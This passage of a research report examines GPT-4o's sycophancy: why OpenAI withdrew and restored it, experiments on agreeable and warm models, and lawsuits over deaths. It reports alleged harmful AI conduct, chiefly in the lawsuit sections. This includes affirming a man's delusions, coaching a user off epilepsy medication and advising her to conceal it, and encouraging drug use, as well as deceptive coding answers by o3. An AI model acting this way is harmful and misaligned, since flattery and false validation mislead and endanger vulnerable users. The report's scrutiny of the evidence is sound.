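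GPT-5 was probably less sycophantic than GPT-4o, though the size of the drop is less certain. OpenAI's offline and live results agree, and one would expect training directly against sycophancy to reduce it. However, OpenAI had a new product to promote, and it ran the only published tests that are certain to have used the right version of GPT-4o. Outside testers had no such interest, but they often couldn't get that version.

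### Why did OpenAI remove GPT-4o?

OpenAI chose separately to train GPT-5 to flatter less and to remove the older models. It could have made GPT-5 the default and left GPT-4o in the menu, so even if GPT-5 was less sycophantic, that doesn't explain the removal.

The best evidence for a safety motive is OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5's launch. In it, the company admitted that GPT-4o in some instances "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", though it called these cases rare. Its remedies were reminders to take a break during long sessions, better tools for detecting distress, and a new way of handling big personal decisions, so that ChatGPT would help users think through a break-up without telling them what to do. OpenAI didn't say that it was about to withdraw the model, or that it should.

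At the launch, OpenAI talked about simplicity. Its system card called GPT-5 "a unified system" and said OpenAI planned to merge the parts into a single model in the near future. The router would learn from which answers people preferred, how often they switched models and whether answers were correct. OpenAI didn't list signs of distress among these signals. It also joked about GPT-4o's departure by asking the model, as Wu notes, to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. That would be odd if OpenAI were withdrawing GPT-4o as unsafe.

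OpenAI also removed o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, and sycophancy can't explain all of these removals. It could have made a safety case for removing some of them. The system card reports that o3 gave deceptive answers in 47% of one set of coding tests, compared with 17% for gpt-5-thinking. In another test, which asked about missing images, the figures were 87% and 9%. But this suggests that OpenAI presented greater honesty as a benefit of the whole new generation, not as a reason to remove GPT-4o in particular.

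GPT-5 was not safer than GPT-4o in every way. The system card shows that gpt-5-main was significantly worse than GPT-4o at refusing requests for threatening hate content and some sexual content, though OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual material to be of low severity. These results are a small part of a long list of tests, many of which showed little change. Still, they would be harder to explain if OpenAI had been replacing GPT-4o mainly for safety.

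Limited computing capacity probably played some part in GPT-4o's removal. Keeping eight old models running uses computers that could run GPT-5, and VentureBeat described strain on OpenAI's infrastructure during the rollout. But Altman didn't give capacity as a reason for removing GPT-4o, and he brought it back in a week when he expected a shortage. Capacity seems to have mattered more for GPT-4.5, which stayed off the cheaper plans even after the reversal because it was expensive to run.

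The strongest evidence against a safety motive is that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. The people most attached to it could use it again if they paid, while free users lost it permanently. That is hard to reconcile with a judgement that the model was too dangerous to offer. Two weeks after the return was complete, OpenAI said publicly that GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on emotional reliance, while still selling access to both.

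Even so, some people at OpenAI may have wanted GPT-4o gone for safety reasons. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff who posts as roon called it "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would "die soon". The post has since disappeared, but Wu documents it. One employee's opinion three months later is weak evidence of why the company acted in August. OpenAI's silence about safety isn't conclusive either, because a company facing possible lawsuits has good reason not to call its most popular model dangerous. Internal discussions from the summer of 2025 would be much better evidence, but OpenAI hasn't published any.

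The restoration can also be defended on safety grounds. Willison cited an argument by Casey Fiesler, a professor, that ChatGPT should be more careful with people seeking life advice, but that someone who already relied on it could be hurt by losing that help overnight. On this view, a company worried about attached users might bring the model back and withdraw it gradually. Altman came close to this when he promised notice of any future retirement, but he made how long GPT-4o would stay depend on a commercial measure, how much subscribers used it.

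## Does users' preference for an agreeable model show that it serves them well?

People's preference for an agreeable chatbot is weak evidence that it serves them well. In experiments, people rated agreeable replies higher even when those replies made them more confident in a position that others had judged wrong. Over several weeks, people grew more attached to a companionable chatbot while enjoying it less. But these experiments mostly tested people without a long history with the chatbot, over short periods. People who had relied on GPT-4o for a year know some things about its effect on them that researchers haven't measured.

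Liking a reply, judging it good later and being better off because of it are different things. The café owner from earlier might have decided that the advice to resign was bad once the losses showed. Or she might never have connected the losses with the chatbot, and gone on recommending it to friends while being worse off. A thumbs-up that evening, or a return to ChatGPT the next day, comes too early to show how she would later judge the reply or whether it left her better off.

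### Did people like GPT-4o's answers, or its name?

People who compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT that August knew which model they were using, so some of their preference may have come from loyalty to GPT-4o or anger at how OpenAI had removed it. A blind comparison hides the models' names, so people judge only the answers.

After GPT-5's launch, Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, funded its own comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5. Its 490 paid evaluators wrote prompts for 850 conversations on subjects such as sensitive life advice, venting and casual chat. Each prompt went to chatgpt-4o-latest, the version of GPT-4o for developers that changed along with ChatGPT's, and to its GPT-5 counterpart, gpt-5-chat-latest. The evaluators saw the replies in random order, labeled "Model A" and "Model B".

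Surge AI's evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the other 9% a tie. Surge AI's conclusion calls this a clear preference for GPT-4o, which overstates it. Without the ties, GPT-4o won about 408 conversations to GPT-5's 366, and if evaluators had no preference, chance would produce a gap at least that big about one time in eight. The true uncertainty is greater, because many evaluators contributed more than one conversation. Campaigners did prefer GPT-4o, but the evaluators, who didn't know the models' names, were close to evenly split.

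The evaluators noticed at least some sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's replies and 2% of GPT-5's, so obvious flattery can't explain most of GPT-4o's wins. GPT-4o's phrasing seemed human to more of them, although they thought both models sounded robotic more than half the time. One wrote that GPT-5 met a "need for logic" but missed the yearning in the prompt, whereas GPT-4o seemed like a friend who sensed it. Another, frustrated by a lack of success in dating, preferred GPT-5 because GPT-4o offered reassurance but no constructive criticism.

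Evaluators also complained that GPT-4o's replies often seemed meant to end the conversation, while GPT-5's follow-up questions invited more. At least for its first replies, this doesn't fit the theory that people liked GPT-4o because it kept them talking.

VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* describes a do-it-yourself version of the test, which an anonymous developer put online that month. Visitors voted on pairs of unlabelled replies and then learned which model they had preferred. A devoted GPT-4o user could discover that they liked GPT-5's answers more. But both tests used replies generated without any information about the person, and people who had talked to GPT-4o for months were attached to their history with it as well as to its prose.

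### Agreeable advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiments on agreeable advice, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They began by measuring how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what people seeking advice had done or planned to do. On general advice questions, human advisers did so in 39% of cases, and the models did so far more often. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

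The Decoder highlighted a case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such parks are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. According to the preprint of the same research by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), this was the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so this kind of sycophancy existed well before the April update.

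Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined they had written one of four posts the forum had condemned, then read an AI-written reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel from their past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had been instructed to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

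The table shows how many points higher or lower people scored after agreeable replies than after disagreeing ones, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, "human" or "AI" author (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
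| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Cheng and colleagues found that participants thought more highly of agreeable replies, even though those replies made them less willing to make amends. Participants also had more trust in the agreeable model's ability and honesty. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of the messages written after disagreeing replies contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after agreeable ones.

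A friendly, human-sounding tone made no detectable difference to people's judgement of the quarrel when the reply's verdict stayed the same, which supports the distinction between warmth and sycophancy. People trusted the same reply less when they were told that an AI, rather than a human, had written it, but it swayed them just as much.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, which limits what they show about GPT-4o. They compared a chatbot that always took the person's side with one that always took the other side, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from flattery raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval.

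In the live chat, nobody had established who was right in the quarrels, which were deliberately ambiguous. Some people whom the critical chatbot persuaded to apologise may not have owed an apology. Only the imagined quarrels had an outside verdict, which came from Reddit and reflects the views of one forum's users.

The preference for agreement was also fairly mild. The agreeable chatbot's average quality rating was 0.46 points, or 9%, higher than the critical chatbot's, which puts the critical chatbot at about 5 out of 7. People gave it that score even though it had been instructed to find them morally in the wrong. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that users only want flattery, but a company could still drift towards flattery by always keeping whichever version scores slightly higher.

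### Does a warmer model make more mistakes?

Cheng and colleagues changed the tone of a reply while keeping its verdict the same. A developer who trains a model to be friendlier can't hold its verdicts fixed in this way, so they may change along with the tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

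Researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies to be warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They trained each model they tested on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

On average, the warm models gave about seven more wrong answers per 100 questions than the originals. Among the four subjects, the increase was largest in medicine, at 8.6 points. The gap widened when the question came with a personal remark, and widened most, to 11.9 points, when the person said they were sad. When people added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France, the warm models gave about 11 more wrong answers per 100 than the originals. The paper's abstract gives a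 range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four subjects and presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question.

Warmth itself seems to cause the extra mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, and these made about as many mistakes as the originals, or fewer. Except for the smallest one, the warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on such tests would have missed the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations in April 2025 had also looked good.

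Surprisingly, training a model on accurate but friendly replies can make it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and white lies often go together in human writing, so a model that learns to imitate the warmth also learns some of the lying. They don't claim that every way of making a model warmer has this effect, and they name training on "warm but honest" disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, as a possible remedy.

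The cold training is at least as relevant to the protests as the warm training. Making GPT-4o colder left its accuracy roughly unchanged, so OpenAI could not have made at least the August 2024 version more accurate simply by making it colder. The experiment provides no direct evidence about the March 2025 version that people campaigned for.

Accuracy matters more for some uses than for others. Someone who asked GPT-4o about a medicine would have been worse off with a friendlier model that got the answer wrong, while someone who wanted company after a bad day may not have asked a factual question at all.

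### Weeks instead of minutes

A single conversation can't show whether people will tire of an agreeable chatbot or come to depend on it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* tested this over four weeks in randomised trials with 3,534 people. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly.

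People enjoyed the relationship-seeking models at first, but according to the 2025 paper on these trials, their enjoyment declined over the four weeks while signs of attachment grew and they became more inclined to seek AI companionship. The researchers describe this as a separation of "liking" from "wanting", which can also happen when people become dependent on something. Using the models brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health. If people can keep wanting a chatbot after they stop enjoying it, their return to it is poor evidence that they still enjoy it, let alone that it benefits them.

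People were most attracted to moderately relationship-seeking models. Seeking a relationship isn't the same as flattering, so the parallel with GPT-4o is loose. Still, users mocked the gushing April update within days, and people grieved for the milder version that replaced it.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports longer-running experiments on sycophancy itself. People who used a sycophantic AI felt no better or worse than people who used a neutral or challenging one, but they came to find dealing with other people more of an effort. Giving people a choice between the three kinds didn't reduce their preference for the sycophantic one, so offering alternatives may not be enough to steer people away from flattery.

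*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports the trial closest to ordinary use of GPT-4o. For 28 days, 981 people used GPT-4o in ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

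The first version of the paper reported some advantages for voice that faded with heavy use. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The original analysis was weakened by adjusting for how long people spent chatting. The voice groups chatted for longer, partly because of the voice, so the adjustment removed some of the comparability that random assignment provides.

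One pattern that remained after the revision was that people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but they didn't assign how much time people spent with the chatbot, so people having a bad month may have talked to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using GPT-4o was better or worse than not using it.

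The trial also had few participants like the campaigners. Its participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, the heaviest user averaged under 28, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations alongside the trial, found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. An average over 981 volunteers could easily hide a large effect, good or bad, on such users.

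### What users can judge for themselves

The case for taking users at their word is stronger than these results might suggest. People experience comfort directly, so when someone reports that talking to GPT-4o eased their anxiety, a researcher with a questionnaire is no better able to judge. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed for *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, thought that people who are ostracised or neurodivergent could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, or from using it much like a journal. Comparing the chatbot with a patient friend is unrealistic for someone who has no one else to talk to at night.

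Some users defend the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT's sycophancy, found positive feelings in about 10% of them and serious concern in about 9.5%. Some users argued that constant validation resembles an established technique in psychotherapy. One person, however, had been "deeply convinced" by the model's praise that a project would succeed.

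Adults also make many choices that experts would advise against, and usually nobody stops them. What counts as a good outcome is partly a value judgement. Cheng and colleagues treat a greater willingness to apologise as the better result, and it probably is for someone who has behaved badly, but a person trying to leave a bullying partner may need to be less willing to apologise.

Long-term users' preference also deserves weight because they had months to find out whether GPT-4o suited them, and people whom it annoyed could stop using it. A product that does nothing for the average volunteer can still help those who keep choosing it, as a hearing aid does. But a habit-forming product would also keep its most devoted users, and in the four-week trials wanting and liking moved in opposite directions. Loyalty alone therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4o helped these users or was merely habit-forming.

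The argument from users' own judgement is strongest when they want comfort and weakest when they want advice. The café owner can tell that a reply encouraged her, but she can't tell that it left out wages, because if she had thought of wages she would have put them in her figures. Cheng and colleagues found that users of the agreeable chatbot called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as users of the critical one described theirs that way.

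People notice sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones, a very large gap for a psychological study. But most users aren't asked to rate sycophancy after each reply, and knowing that a model flatters doesn't tell them which compliments are undeserved. In a few of the online discussions, people complained that ChatGPT's feedback meant nothing once it would validate anything.

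A user's own judgement of a chatbot also leaves out its effects on other people. If the chatbot takes the user's side in a quarrel, the friend they quarrelled with, who didn't choose the chatbot, may never get an apology.

The most useful evidence about people who had relied on GPT-4o for a year would come from following them after they lost it. This was possible in August 2025, when free users lost the model for good and paying customers got it back within days. Researchers could have asked both groups about their mood and friendships six months later, allowing for other differences between them. If those who lost GPT-4o felt relieved by then, or had gone back to seeing friends, that would count heavily against the preference they expressed in August. If they were still lonelier than before, that would support that preference.

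## What harm has been attributed to GPT-4o, and how strong is the evidence?

Relatives and former users have sued OpenAI over suicides, a killing, delusions and a fatal change of medication, and in most of these cases they blame GPT-4o. Trials that follow volunteers for a few weeks could hardly detect harm this rare, so lawsuits are the main source of evidence about it. The chat logs in them are good evidence of what the model wrote to particular people, but much weaker evidence that its replies caused the harm. No court seems to have ruled on whether they did by the start of December 2026.

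### Suicide and delusions

Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that ChatGPT became his "confidant and therapist" and that OpenAI let dangerous conversations continue although it had the technology to stop them. They also allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods of suicide. In a passage of the complaint quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2025), they argue that a trusted person might have sent him to get professional help, whereas ChatGPT "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place".

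On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded in a post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In court it denied responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's argument that any harm came from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That may well be accurate, but it doesn't show how bad ChatGPT's other replies were.

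The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits on 6 November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the four as Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joseph Ceccanti (48). The other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, are suing on their own behalf over psychological harm. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), Shamblin's parents allege that the harm began with ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o.

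The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", in the words of Fortune (2025). The public evidence supports only part of this claim. The staff discussions of sycophancy that the New York Times uncovered were about the April update, nearly a year after GPT-4o's first release. If someone at OpenAI gave a similar warning a year earlier, the litigation could bring out internal documents that show it.

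The case that best fits the definition of sycophancy is a murder-suicide. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Their estates are suing OpenAI separately. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports allegations that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him and told him he wasn't crazy. If the logs confirm this, ChatGPT affirmed a false belief, and Adams was harmed without having chosen to use it.

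### Advice to stop epilepsy medication

Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu sued on 27 October 2026 over the death of their daughter, Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer who had lived with epilepsy since she was 14. She died in February 2026, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* gives the fullest account of the complaint. Wan was losing her job and worried that her medication was affecting her speech in interviews. When she asked ChatGPT about a lower dose in January, it first recommended medical supervision. Her parents allege that it then gave her a plan to stop completely in about 25 days, advised her to hide this from her doctors, and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed what she was doing. When she described confusion and memory gaps, it allegedly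 said they were caused by her brain adjusting. After she reported a seizure, it allegedly encouraged her to continue.

A model that first cautions a user and then helps them get round the caution is being sycophantic, because it has shifted towards what they wanted to hear. The stakes are far higher than in the café owner's case. The alleged advice to conceal the change goes further than flattery and might have a different cause.

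GPT-4o was by then a paid option, so Wan had probably picked it from the menu. If so, her case involves the model that OpenAI brought back after the August protests. She was also an extremely heavy user. Her parents count 10,761 messages in September 2025, or about 360 a day.

OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking". According to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026), the company also said that Wan had used an older version, that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. OpenAI had not yet responded in court when the first reports appeared.

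In a related case from May 2026, the parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, allege that GPT-4o acted as a "drug coach". Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) reports their claim that the model encouraged dangerous drug use and failed to warn him about lethal combinations.

### Which cases involve GPT-4o?

Many news reports group all the suits against OpenAI together, but some have little or nothing to do with GPT-4o.

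| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | ChatGPT became a confidant and validated self-destructive thoughts | GPT-4o, before the April update |
| Seven suits of November 2025 | ChatGPT fostered dependency and affirmed users' emotions | GPT-4o |
| Adams and Soelberg | ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusions about his mother | GPT-4o |
| Nelson | ChatGPT encouraged drug use | GPT-4o |
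| Wan | ChatGPT planned and encouraged stopping medication | GPT-4o, after its return in August 2025 |
| Habib | ChatGPT led a boy into dark philosophical conversations | Not named in the lawyers' announcement |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | OpenAI failed to alert the police to a dangerous user | Not the main issue |

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI released the April update that it later withdrew for flattery, so his case can't be about that version. OpenAI withdrew the update so quickly that most of what the other plaintiffs describe probably also came from ordinary versions of GPT-4o.

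The first eight cases all involve a model named GPT-4o, but not a single version of it, although the lawyers' petition to have them handled together claims that they involve the same product "and even version". Raine had been using ChatGPT since September 2024, and OpenAI updated GPT-4o in January and again in March 2025. If the cases reach trial, the experts will have to establish which version of GPT-4o each person was using, as researchers have had to do.

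The Habib case needs the most care. Charbel Habib and Soha Samaha, a Lebanese couple, sued in October 2026 over the suicide of their 15-year-old son, Mathias. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the relevant conversations ran from January 2026, when he asked whether Stoicism was a cult, until his death on 22 April. His parents allege that ChatGPT steered him from Marcus Aurelius to nihilism. His father said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

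OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, so Habib's conversations in the last two months of his life must have been with another model. The earlier ones were with GPT-4o only if he had a paid account and had selected it. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) expect the case to join proceedings about "GPT-4o's design and deployment", but they don't specify in their announcement which model he used. If the allegations are accurate, they are evidence that the danger remained after GPT-4o was removed.

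### Why the plaintiffs blame sycophancy

American product liability law allows an injured person to sue the maker of a defective product without proving carelessness. In their petition, the plaintiffs allege five defects in GPT-4o's design: "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions," a memory that stored intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. They also argue that OpenAI failed to warn people about the risks.

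The plaintiffs are suing over the model's design because they hope to avoid two defences that technology companies often use. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what other people post, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech. A claim about one harmful reply looks like a claim about speech, so the plaintiffs argue instead that OpenAI trained a model to agree with people and that this was dangerous for some of them. That looks more like a claim about a defective product, such as a car with faulty brakes.

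These defences have already failed for social media companies in a California trial court. In June 2026 a judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed a young user regardless of the content she saw, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. The analogy with chatbots is also imperfect, because Instagram's infinite feed is easy to separate from the posts in it, while a chatbot's sycophancy appears only in its words.

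OpenAI's first defence is that product liability law doesn't apply. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service", which would put it outside the rules for defective products. OpenAI made a similar argument in November 2026 in the suits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada. It also invoked the First Amendment in those suits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026).

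The nearest precedent is a suit against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. According to National Law Review, the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for defendants, argues that the question stayed open. The ruling came before trial and the parties later settled, so OpenAI's opponents can take some encouragement from it but can't rely on it heavily.

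The Wans' lawyers also base an argument on OpenAI's Model Spec. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that the document makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users can't override, but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice less authority. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI knew how to build a stricter safeguard and reserved it for copyright. This is a fair point about priorities but a weaker one about engineering, because a model can recognise a request for song lyrics more easily than it can tell a dangerous medical question from a routine one, such as what to do after missing a dose.

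OpenAI could also argue in its defence that GPT-4o was a normal product of its time, since outside tests found sycophancy in every Google and Anthropic model they covered. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI had written a rule against sycophancy before any of these deaths, and that its next model was less sycophantic in the company's own tests.

### Where the proceedings stand

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, granted the petition to coordinate the California cases and paused all twelve suits that had accumulated by then until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, which is suing on behalf of Suzanne Adams's estate, opposed it.

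By 1 December 2026, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question. The growth from 12 suits to 33 shows that more people blame ChatGPT and that lawyers think they could win, but not that the harm itself is growing.

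Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that a similar state court case by Adams's estate was not reason enough to dismiss the federal one. He did not decide whether the allegations were true.

State governments have sued too. Florida did so in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits that share outside lawyers and many identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. Their other complaints range from bad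 tax advice to the collection of children's data.

A state that sues over misleading safety claims may not need to prove that GPT-4o caused any particular death, so these cases may be easier to win but provide less evidence of whether GPT-4o caused harm. tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports that California's November 2026 suit concerns the experimental OpenAI models that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that July, not GPT-4o.

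### How many users show signs of a crisis?

OpenAI published estimates on 27 October 2025, in the post that compared GPT-4o with the October version of GPT-5. The table applies OpenAI's percentages to the 800 million weekly users Altman had announced earlier that month.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
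| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The 0.05% figure includes messages with implicit signs of suicidal thinking, so it is broader than the user figure beside it. One person may also show more than one sign, so adding the rows together could count some people more than once.

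OpenAI produced these figures by working with clinicians to write guides describing each kind of conversation, then estimating how often such conversations occur in real traffic. It did not interview or diagnose anyone. It warned that the estimates could change materially, because these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement have large effects. If a detector wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 1,000, it would flag about 800,000 of 800 million users by mistake, more than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania.

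These figures cover ChatGPT as a whole, nearly three months after GPT-5 became the default. OpenAI didn't break them down by model, so they can't show how many people were in crisis while using GPT-4o. But they show that people in crisis will constantly be using a chatbot with this many users, so how it answers them matters a great deal.

They also don't show that ChatGPT put anyone in that state. People planned suicide before chatbots existed, and some now turn to ChatGPT because they are already desperate. The 0.15% figure could be the same whether ChatGPT was making people worse, helping them or having no effect. To measure ChatGPT's effect, OpenAI would need a comparable figure for similar people who don't use it or who use a different version.

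### What chat logs can and can't prove

Chat logs are better evidence than most lawsuits over suicide have, because they record the alleged influence word for word. But plaintiffs' complaints quote the passages that help their case, so a fair reading requires the full chat history.

Even with a complete log, we can't know what would have happened without the chatbot. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at roughly the world average of nine per 100,000 a year, that would be 72,000 deaths annually, even if the chatbot contributed to none of them. Many of those people would have talked to it about how they felt, so we should expect distressing final conversations even with a harmless chatbot. The replies are incriminating if they encouraged someone whom a sensible listener would have tried to stop.

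The Wan case has the clearest chain of events. Stopping antiseizure medication can bring on seizures, and the complaint cites a low level of the drug after her death. But her parents describe frequent seizures before the change, and she had her own reasons to want a lower dose. She might have reduced it without ChatGPT, though perhaps more slowly or with a doctor's knowledge. The chatbot's first answer recommended supervision, so a court would largely have to decide whether she would have followed that advice if the model had kept giving it.

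Causation is harder to establish when the alleged injury is a change in someone's beliefs. Judge Seeborg pointed out that whether GPT-4o caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions and whether it caused Soelberg's suicide may be separate questions. Soelberg had been through a divorce and had struggled with alcohol, and a delusional person can find confirmation in many places. Unlike most of them, ChatGPT was available all night and allegedly agreed with him.

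In an American civil case, plaintiffs only have to show that their account is more likely than not to be true, so the Raines or the Wans could win with a chat log, a medical history and expert testimony. Neither a verdict in their favour nor a settlement would establish how often GPT-4o harmed people.

### A study that could show cause

OpenAI may already hold some of the necessary data. Its A/B test in April 2025 compared the flattering version of GPT-4o with the March version. If OpenAI still has those conversations and chose the users at random, it could run its October detection methods on both groups and compare how often signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or attachment appeared. The trial was probably short, though, and people may confide more in a warm chatbot, so its conversations could contain more signs of distress even if it caused none. Asking both groups about their wellbeing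 outside ChatGPT would have avoided this second problem.

Deaths would be a more reliable outcome, but they are so rare that a trial would need nearly five million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in a suicide rate of nine per 100,000. OpenAI has enough users, but no ethics board should let it give millions of people a model suspected of being dangerous.

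A study of past cases is more realistic. Researchers could match each user who died by suicide or was hospitalized with psychosis with several users who had shown similar distress a few months earlier but came to no such harm. People who didn't know the outcomes would then rate the replies both groups had received. If the harmed users had received clearly more sycophantic replies at the same level of distress, that would be serious evidence against the model. The study would need OpenAI's logs, medical records and the consent of patients or bereaved families. The California litigation will probably give experts the plaintiffs' logs, but not those of comparable users who weren't harmed.

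## How did OpenAI respond after restoring GPT-4o, and why did the February 2026 retirement hold?

After restoring GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI spent six months trying to make ChatGPT safer for people in distress and friendlier for people who found GPT-5 cold. Paying customers could still choose GPT-4o, but a different model answered some of their most personal messages. OpenAI retired GPT-4o again in February 2026 and did not reverse the decision, although #keep4o posts peaked around this removal rather than the first. The retirement probably held mainly because few people still used GPT-4o by then. But OpenAI had made the model harder to use, so low use is a poor measure of how many people wanted it.

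### A different model for sensitive conversations

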